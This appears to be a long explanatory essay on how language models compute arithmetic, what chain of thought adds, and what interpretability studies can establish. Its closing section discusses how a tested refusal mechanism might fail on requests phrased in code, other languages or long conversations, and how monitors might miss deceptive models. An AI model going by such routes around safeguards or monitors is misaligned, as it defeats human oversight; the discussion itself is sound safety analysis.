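| Format | Median accuracy | Share of top neurons also on the numeral list (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87% | |
| English words | 36% | 25% |
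| Spanish words | 18% | 14% |
| Italian words | 7% | 13% |

Models whose lists overlapped more also did better in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58). In Italian, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. Within a single model, correct answers were usually more likely on problems where the model relied more on the numeral neurons. The model almost always failed on problems written in words when it hardly used these neurons, but it could also fail when it did use them.

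The method can make predictions without correct answers, which is useful when checking a new format. But it is not always the best predictor. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token explained about as much of the variation as the method did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

The overlap also doesn't explain why a model fails. If a model doesn't recognize *quarantaquattro* as 44, it can't deliver the right number to its addition neurons, however well they work. A person who can add but doesn't know Italian would fail in the same way.

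## What changes when a model can write out its steps?

Most people need paper to add two thirty-digit numbers. A language model can also write down intermediate steps in its chain of thought, and this changes what it can compute.

### Why a single pass runs out of steps

Within one forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. A result that first appears in layer 30 of a 32-layer model can't return to layer 5. But if the model writes the result as a token, the next pass reads it in at the first layer, as *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore run up to 3,200 layers in sequence instead of 32. The tokens also act as a memory, because every later pass can read them.

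A single pass can do thousands of calculations in parallel, but only a limited number one after another. Suppose a network has to decide whether a string of 1,024 ones and zeros contains an even number of ones. Keeping a tally from left to right takes 1,024 steps. But a network can combine neighbouring symbols into pairs in its first layer, combine the pairs into fours in its second, and finish in ten layers.

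Some tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, seem to have no such shortcut. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that theorists widely believe no circuit of fixed depth can do this for series of every length. The paper proves that a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can. A few steps add little. Many sequential problems probably require a number of steps that grows in proportion to the length of the input, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any computer program, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes.

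In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers could work out the result of 8 to 128 successive rearrangements, with 60 possible results. Networks that wrote down the running result after each rearrangement solved every length. When the researchers erased this text before the network answered, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Networks that never wrote anything did well only on short series, though those with more layers handled longer ones.

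The researchers also erased the chains of thought of larger reasoning models on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing them all. A finished chain often states the answer, so a model can find it without following the argument again. The experiment therefore shows that the models depended on the text, but not that they needed every step.

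### 47 × 36, both ways

Arithmetic is a different case from the rearrangement puzzle. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that circuits of fixed depth can add and multiply whole numbers of any length, if they have enough gates and some of the gates can count. A single pass has room for a small multiplication if it does several parts at once:

| Stage | In a single pass | Written out |
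|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four digit products: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 3 = 21, 4 × 3 = 12 | 47 × 6 = 282 |
| 2 | Column totals: 42 units, 24 + 21 = 45 tens, 12 hundreds | 47 × 30 = 1,410 |
| 3 | Carries: 45 + 4 = 49 tens, 12 + 4 = 16 hundreds | 282 + 1,410 = 1,692 |
| 4 | Answer: 1,692 | Answer: 1,692 |

The middle column shows one possible method and doesn't describe a particular model. A model that uses this method must compute nearly all of these results before it writes anything. Llama-3-8B, for example, groups digits in threes from the left, so the first token of its answer has to be "169". When a model writes out its steps, each line is a smaller problem, and the model can still read the earlier lines.

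Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network that used a separate pass for each digit of the answer. Even so, it learned something like the middle column for four-digit numbers only when its training also covered the intermediate results.

Writing out steps probably helps with arithmetic mainly by making the method easier to learn. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) concludes that written steps help only with tasks that need a lot of successive computation. Addition doesn't need much, since fixed-depth circuits can do it, yet the paper cites an early experiment in which written steps greatly improved addition of numbers longer than those in training.

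### Paper does less for people

Mental arithmetic differs from a single pass through a model because a person can keep taking steps without writing anything. Someone can spend half a minute on 47 × 36 in silence, and the main difficulty is remembering 282 (47 × 6) while working out 1,410 (47 × 30). Paper helps that person mostly by storing such intermediate results. A model can reread the whole question in every pass, but it has to write something useful to take extra successive steps, and what it writes also serves as its memory.

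If a model writes a row of dots instead of its steps, each dot gives it another pass, and with suitable training it can use these passes to do calculations in parallel. But dots can't fully replace written steps, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

### Decoding a cipher one letter at a time

A model may write out steps without following them. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) studies this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. The task separates difficulty from familiarity because a shift of 13 requires the most steps along the alphabet but is by far the most common in online text, where people use it to hide spoilers.

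The researchers asked GPT-4 to decode seven-letter strings in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by the same number of places, from 1 to 25. Without written steps, it decoded no strings correctly for most shifts. When it wrote out the decoding one letter per line, it got an average of 32 per cent right. It could do the arithmetic involved, since it was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters.

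Three factors affected its accuracy. The first was the probability of the answer. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 of 100 common words such as "mariner", but only 26 of 100 nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw". The second was memorization, which produced a peak at 13. The third was the number of hidden steps for each letter. Apart from the peak, accuracy fell as the shift rose towards 12 and recovered towards 25. This fits a procedure that moves

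min(n, 26 − n)

places for a shift of n, taking the shorter way round the alphabet, with some risk of error at each place. GPT-4 also sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Comparing the written letters with the final answers gives a more surprising result. These are the counts for a shift of 13:

| Written letters | Final answer | Common words | Nonsense strings |
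|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Correct | 15 | 7 |
| All correct | Wrong | 1 | 9 |
| At least one wrong | Correct | 55 | 19 |
| At least one wrong | Wrong | 29 | 65 |

Most of the correct answers followed steps that contained errors. GPT-4 may have replaced an unlikely string with a likely word, or recalled the decoded word directly. But writing out the letters still helped. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps. They conclude that its performance reflects both memorization and a noisy, probabilistic form of reasoning.

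Accuracy would also fall with distance if the model had learned small heuristics, such as "the letter before D is C", and could combine only a few of them in one pass. That limit should cause a sudden drop, whereas an independent chance q of an error at each place would make accuracy over m places decline smoothly, as (1 − q)ᵐ. The study didn't test one explanation against the other.

This disagreement is about the pass that decodes a single letter. A table of 650 entries would cover every combination of 26 letters and 25 shifts. A model that reliably looked up one letter per line would have an algorithm for words of any length, just as the column machine does with its hundred single-digit sums. Writing out the steps lets the model repeat the decoding for each letter, even if it decodes each one with a table or a few heuristics.

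### How simple can the predictor be?

In theory, the device that produces each step can be extremely simple. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied linear predictors, which choose the next token by adding up weighted contributions from the earlier ones. A linear predictor can't decide in one step whether exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. But it can if it first writes an intermediate token z:

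z = 1 if x + y ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise;

answer = 1 if x + y − 2z ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

If x and y are both 1, z is 1 and the answer is 0; if only one of them is 1, z is 0 and the answer is 1. Each written token acts as one gate in a circuit, and a large enough circuit can compute anything a program can compute in a limited time. Malach proves that a linear predictor can also learn to do this efficiently if its training examples include the intermediate steps. More powerful predictors can use fewer steps but may be much harder to train.

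Malach also tested the idea on a small scale by training a network with no attention and only two nonlinear layers on four-digit multiplications with the steps written out. It got 96.9 per cent of new problems right, compared with the 5.3 per cent Malach cites for GPT-4.

Correct written work is therefore weak evidence that a model understands what it is doing. It shows that the model and its text together carried out a procedure on that problem, but a very simple predictor could have learned the steps from examples. The calculation is still real, because one can follow the steps of any algorithm without understanding the whole. If understanding means knowing why the steps work, or finding them without a demonstration, the evidence has to come from problems for which training supplied no worked solution.

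A model's written steps may be a better guide to how it reached its answer when it can do little computation between one token and the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) predicts that chains of thought will be more transparent in such models. A linear predictor is the extreme example because it can keep intermediate results only in the text it writes.

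### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on large ones, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less, although they had room to write more.

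In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written with the model Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen argued that a full list of moves could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. He also reported that models could write a correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained errors, but the impossible puzzles were a real flaw in the original tests.

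Occasional slips could also cause a collapse. A model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle in only 36 per cent of attempts, and would almost never complete the 15-disk puzzle. But slips don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, or why one model made about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest, because later models are far more capable.

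### Teaching a model to carry out the steps

A model can master every step of a calculation and still fail to complete it. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit, writing out every operation in words. Before training it on whole multiplications, they taught it to multiply two digits, add a carry, pick out a digit and attach a digit to the left of a number. This preparation raised accuracy on whole multiplications from 13.5 to 42.1 per cent.

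Just before the last stage of training, the model scored at least 99 per cent on each part, so independent errors would have ruined only about one in ten multiplications of a five-digit number. Most failures must therefore have come from combining the parts, unless the last stage damaged what the model had already learned. The model also tended to stop too early, so the researchers had to prompt it to continue. More practice might have helped, since the last stage used only 1,800 examples, while Malach's network trained on 100 million sequences.

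Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, instead trained a small transformer to run random programs with no particular purpose. By writing out small steps, the network could also run programs that people had written, including ones for binary addition and multiplication. This is good evidence that transformers can learn to follow unfamiliar algorithms, which the theorems about their power don't guarantee. But the network received each algorithm as part of its input, so it didn't have to discover it.

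### Hiding what doesn't matter

A long chain of thought keeps text in view that is irrelevant to the current step. A person adding column by column can ignore the other columns. *Recursive language models* do something similar by calling a fresh copy of themselves for each part of a problem. In the strictest version, the copy receives only its own part and returns only its answer.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model call itself to process prompts more than ten times longer than it could otherwise read. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved that any computable problem can be split up recursively, and that doing so can exponentially shorten the text in view at any moment.

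In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether this isolation also changes what a network learns. They trained two six-layer transformers on the same calculations, in which only the last digit of each result is kept. For example, to solve add(square(double(2)), 1), a network doubles 2 to get 4, squares 4 to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7. One network read everything written so far, while the other read only the part it was solving.

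| Length of the written calculation | Network that saw everything | Network that saw one part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times the training limit | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The first network was soon scoring close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten possible answers. The unfamiliar length of the text alone could explain this, so the researchers also tested directly for shortcuts. In one set of training problems, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. Both networks solved new problems of this kind perfectly. When the two values no longer matched, the network that saw everything got 7 per cent right and gave the misleading value 93 per cent of the time, while the isolated network got 87 per cent right.

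The first network could have learned the correct rule, but a simpler wrong rule fitted its training examples equally well. Isolation ruled out that shortcut by hiding the value it depended on. However, the training examples showed both networks how to divide up each problem, which is a large part of the algorithm.

### New theorems, old sums

By autumn 2026, models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described several such results from OpenAI in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions to many optimization problems is extremely hard. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. Another result was a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in very slightly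 fewer than n log n steps, compared with about n² for the schoolbook method. David Harvey wrote in a note published the same month that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible.

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reported that this result also came with a machine-checked proof.

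Memorized answers can't explain these results, because there were no known solutions to memorize. To produce a long proof that Lean accepts, a system has to apply rules of inference correctly to new statements many times. Some of the results are themselves algorithms, such as the multiplication method, which works for numbers of any length. The whole system can therefore find general procedures and apply general rules of reasoning.

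A system that writes out its steps includes the text the model writes and rereads as well as its forward passes, and it can also include many failed attempts and a checker that rejects mistakes. It could reach correct answers even if individual passes produce heuristic guesses, as long as later steps catch the bad ones. A machine-checked proof is correct however the system found it, so we learn little from it about the computation behind each token. A model that discovers a faster way to multiply may still add 36 and 59 the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did, by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

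## What can an interpretability study establish about a learned mechanism?

Researchers still disagree about whether language models add with heuristics or with a Clock, although both sides can inspect every weight of nearly the same models. A similar disagreement arose over a network trained on the board game Othello. Some researchers found a model of the board in the network, and others found a bag of heuristics. This case is easier to judge than addition because the rules are short and anyone can work out the correct board from the list of moves.

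### One Othello network, two descriptions

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one of the player's other discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. The training data included neither the rules nor the board, and there are far too many possible games to memorize, yet the network's top prediction is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal state, which worked with nonlinear probes but not with linear ones.

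Neel Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes also work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A disc is black if it is "mine" when Black is to move, or "yours" when White is to move. No single weighted sum can correctly combine the "mine" or "yours" label with whose turn it is, so a linear probe for "black" fails even though the network encodes the board simply.

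The evidence that the network uses this information comes from editing its internal state. When researchers changed that state so that the probe decoded a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

Researchers on Nanda's 2024 training programme then investigated how the network computes the state of the board and how it derives legal moves from it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, they describe many small rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are not empty, one rule shifts the network's estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". If B4 or C4 is really "mine", this introduces an error that later layers have to correct.

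The researchers also looked for neurons that detect legal moves. A move is legal if a straight line runs from the empty square through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own, and the board allows 1,036 such patterns. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Neurons in three of the later layers covered 75 per cent of the patterns at that standard, and 91 per cent at a slightly lower one.

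Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly affected other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 per cent, so those neurons suppress moves. The researchers' best guess is that the network has only a collection of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it.

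The two descriptions are mostly compatible. The probes and edits show what the network represents partway through its computation, and the small rules show how it computes that representation. The descriptions conflict only if having a model of the board also means having learned the rules of the game in a compact form. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) comes close to that reading. It defines a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure, and treats success at Othello as a sign that language models learn rules and don't merely memorize patterns. But a bag of heuristics can also produce an accurate representation of the board, so probes and edits can't establish that the network has learned the rules in a compact form.

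Heuristics may be close to the best that such a network can do. Which discs a move flips depends on who owns them, which depends on earlier flips, back to the start of the game. A person can keep track by updating the board after every move. The network has eight layers for a game of about 60 moves and, as noted in a comment on the 2024 analysis, can't send a finished board from one move back to its lower layers for the next.

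A long list of patterns could also be part of an algorithm. The board has only one size, so a network that represented the board and detected all 1,036 patterns without error would have a complete procedure for finding legal moves. A short program could generate the whole list from the rule about trapped lines. The neurons the researchers found fall somewhat short of a complete procedure.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

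In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses and could predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

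They trained the network on simulated solar systems until it could predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had never seen. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. A network that already relied on this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. Instead, its predictions were poor. When the researchers used an automatic search to find a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

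Vafa and colleagues call this kind of test an *inductive bias probe*. They retrain a network on many small, invented tasks and examine how it extends each one to new inputs. If a task has yes-or-no answers that depend only on the true state of the world, two numbers summarize the results:

R = P(same prediction | same state),

D = P(different predictions | different states).

A network that always gives the same answer scores 1 on R but 0 on D, so a good result requires high scores on both. In Othello, different orders of play can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on Othello relied more on which moves were legal next than on the board. A network may therefore encode a board that researchers can read, and use it to predict moves, without relying on it when it learns a new task. Networks that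 did better on these tests also did better when the researchers retrained them on new tasks that depended on the true state.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the training set-up for the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each a separate token. The network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and did so only roughly. In its codes for position, a circular orbit became four blurred clumps. Without accurate positions, it had no reliable way to calculate the distance r. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

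Their other change was to limit how much of the orbit the network could see. With a long stretch of it, a network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. If **r**(t) is the planet's position at time t, measured from the sun, and M is the sun's mass, then over a short time step Δt,

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM Δt² **r**(t) / |**r**(t)|³.

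The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. The network developed internal representations of the force when it was given only the most recent positions, but fitted ellipses when it was given many.

So transformers can learn to represent the force, but good predictions don't show whether they have learned it. For a single planet and its sun, fitting an ellipse predicts the orbit as exactly as applying Newton's law. The two methods differ only on other tasks, such as predicting forces, and anyone who claims that a network has "learned physics" has to specify which of those tasks the claim covers.

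### How many explanations fit one network?

Tests of a network's internal steps can also leave several explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network small enough to check almost every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, for example:

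(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y),

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x).

The researchers first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination. They found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical step, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Next, they started from two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for the steps of each in the network. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

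Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and two circuits may differ only in a connection that hardly matters. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between the explanations. When the researchers trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell. But the problem also occurs beyond XOR. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

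Arguably, an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that such explanations may be enough for some purposes. They also acknowledge that language models may differ from their toy networks, but think that anyone who relies on this difference should show why it would make explanations unique.

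The reply works only where the rival explanations make the same predictions. A number code and a collection of separate rules could both account for every sum below 200 but make different predictions about 700 + 250.

### A mapping flexible enough to fit anything

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind interchange interventions as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about networks. To test an algorithm this way, researchers must map its steps to parts of the network's internal state, and most use sets of neurons or linear directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such limits on the mapping, any network that solves a task can be mapped perfectly to almost any algorithm for it.

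The proof assumes that the network has enough neurons, that each input produces a different state in every layer, and that for any given answer, every layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough mapping can then identify the input from the state, work out what the algorithm would do, and choose a state that produces the same answer, even if the network itself doesn't carry out the algorithm.

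Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with sentences about two people. If a sentence mentions Juana and Kristi and ends "Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, then names the other. With a flexible mapping, the results of swaps matched this algorithm 100 per cent of the time in untrained language models with random weights.

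Linear mappings followed the models' real abilities more closely. In a model with 410 million weights, they matched the algorithm better as the model learned the task. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle against loose definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever a suitable mapping exists, but pointing this out may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict how the network handles new inputs.

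They give the example of a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and says whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the two results, the child should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. By this standard, Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping is a poor explanation, because it failed on test sentences with names that were not in its training data.

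Geiger and colleagues also consider networks that follow an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a network adds correctly except that it answers 5 to 68 + 57. An algorithm that includes this exception describes the network exactly, while ordinary addition fails to predict one of the network's answers. Ordinary addition may still be the better explanation, because it is simpler and because a network that keeps learning from its mistakes will probably move towards it.

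Most of the experiments on arithmetic used neurons or linear directions, so the theorem doesn't undermine them directly. But Grant and colleagues found that two different counting programs fitted the same networks once their search was flexible enough. A useful safeguard is to repeat the search on an untrained network. If the search finds the algorithm there too, then finding it in the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned.

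### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for instance by keeping only the few directions along which its internal state varies most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether these simplified versions still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

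One study trained small transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})". After "([", the next closing bracket has to be "]", so the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly, and got about 75 per cent right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

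The researchers then reduced the codes that guide attention in the second layer to four dimensions. The simplified networks made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar arrangements, but on new ones they often made mistakes where the originals were right. The strongest directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or an even depth. These facts were enough for familiar arrangements, but the original networks also used finer distinctions to handle new ones.

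Another simplification caused the opposite error, an overestimate of the original network's performance. The researchers made the second layer attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

The same problem appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of these networks predicted their behavior less accurately on other programming languages than on Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and repeated names, where a network has to use one precise piece of information. It was smaller for predictions that depended on many nearby clues. The simplified versions were not clearly less accurate on Java code with deeper nesting.

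Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They also chose the simplified codes from training strings, and more varied strings might have given better codes. But researchers who study arithmetic take the same risk when they fit a description to a narrow range of inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers below 100, and GPT-J's codes for numbers jump at 100.

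### Is everything a bag of heuristics?

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a logical rule or an entry in a table. Each layer applies many heuristics and passes the results to later layers. According to this *heuristics hypothesis*, networks handle new inputs by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

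Under this definition, a heuristic can be reliable. The column machine also consists of simple functions, so it would count as a bag of heuristics even though it is an algorithm. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the claim that a network has learned an algorithm, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

The paper acknowledges a more serious weakness. Any computation can be split into heuristics if enough of them are allowed, so the hypothesis is consistent with anything a future system might do. The paper responds that the testable part is whether people can understand the pieces. A successful explanation should be faithful to the network's computation, leave out nothing important, include nothing unnecessary and make sense to a person, probably with help from AI.

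One reader objected that this doesn't follow from the hypothesis. A single logic gate is easy to understand, but a list of all the gates in a computer would not explain how the computer works. The reader suggested adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others, so that an experiment could disprove the hypothesis. The author agreed that this would make a stronger hypothesis but wanted more experiments first, and expected even a long list of heuristics to be easier to understand than the original network.

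The objection is a good one. The author estimates that a single forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, and understanding each of them would not be enough to predict what they do together. A list of heuristics is much more useful if a short rule generates it, because without a rule the known entries give no reason to expect any particular new one. For example, the rule about trapped lines generates all 1,036 Othello patterns, so anyone who knows it can predict which patterns a complete network should detect.

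The author also warns of a *streetlight effect*, named after the joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so researchers should expect to collect more evidence for heuristics even if a network also contains complex structures.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned to recognize one easy feature and one hard one. The two strongest directions in its internal state were enough to identify the easy feature perfectly, but identifying the hard feature better than chance required at least four. A study that examined only the top two directions would have missed that the network had learned the hard feature.

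### What a claim about a mechanism should state

A claim about a mechanism is much easier to check if it covers five points:

1. **The range of inputs.** Nikankin and colleagues' results, for example, may not apply to numbers above 300 or to problems that the model got wrong.
2. **The share of behaviour explained.** This should include a comparison with rival explanations. A good fit means little if a simpler rule, or the same search on an untrained network, does equally well.
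3. **A causal test.** Changing the proposed parts should change the output in the way the explanation predicts.
4. **Predicted failures.** If a network uses an imprecise rule, the explanation should identify the inputs on which it goes wrong.
5. **A test outside the range.** The researchers should make these predictions before they see the results.

Two earlier studies meet most of these standards:

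| | Addition modulo 113 (Nanda and colleagues) | Comparing metric lengths (Sasaki and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | All 12,769 sums | Numerals from 0.001 to 10,000, four units |
| Share explained | 95% of the variation in the network's scores | 82% of the variation in the model's preferences |
| Causal test | Removing five frequencies destroys its ability to add | Swapping the proposed differences shifts the answers |
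| Predicted failures | None, because the network gets every sum right | Close comparisons in which numerals and units favour different answers |
| Outside the range | Not needed, because the range covers the whole task | The same pattern of errors with masses and imperial units |

Sasaki and colleagues fitted their explanations to 20,000 comparisons and measured the share explained on 5,000 others, so a high share couldn't come from fitting chance details of the first set.

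Predicted failures are especially informative, because an explanation of why a model succeeds may not explain why it fails. For example, Nikankin and colleagues' count of matching heuristics did not predict which problems Llama-3-8B would get wrong.

### From tested prompts to untested ones

These standards matter most when people use interpretability to judge whether a model is safe. A model's own account of its reasoning is not enough, since Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. Suppose researchers find a mechanism that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and they confirm on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts that the mechanism is active and the model refuses.

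If the true rate of exceptions is p, the chance of seeing none in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p ≈ 3/n, so 1,000 prompts without an exception are consistent with an exception rate of about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests could comply with about 3,000 of them.

That calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. If the researchers tested only plain English, the result puts no limit on how often the model might fail when requests are written in code or another language, or spread over a long conversation. The mechanism might not respond to such requests, or it might work as before but be outweighed by another part of the model that was inactive in the tests. People who try to get around a model's safeguards look for such cases.

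Explaining individual answers doesn't solve this problem. The heuristics essay says that completely explaining a single forward pass would be a limited success, but that the explanation need not reveal what the model would do with a different input. The essay also calls it reasonable to assume that a deceptive model would use different heuristics from an honest one, even when both give the same answer. Researchers would have to test that assumption on models known to deceive, and a monitor that works on those might still miss another kind of deception.

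A more promising approach is to check whether a known mechanism is working on each new input. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment that located the steps a language model used to decide whether a price lay between two others. Checking those steps helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly after minor changes to the question, such as a different currency. A similar check could reveal that a safety mechanism had not recognized a request, but it would not detect an undiscovered second mechanism.
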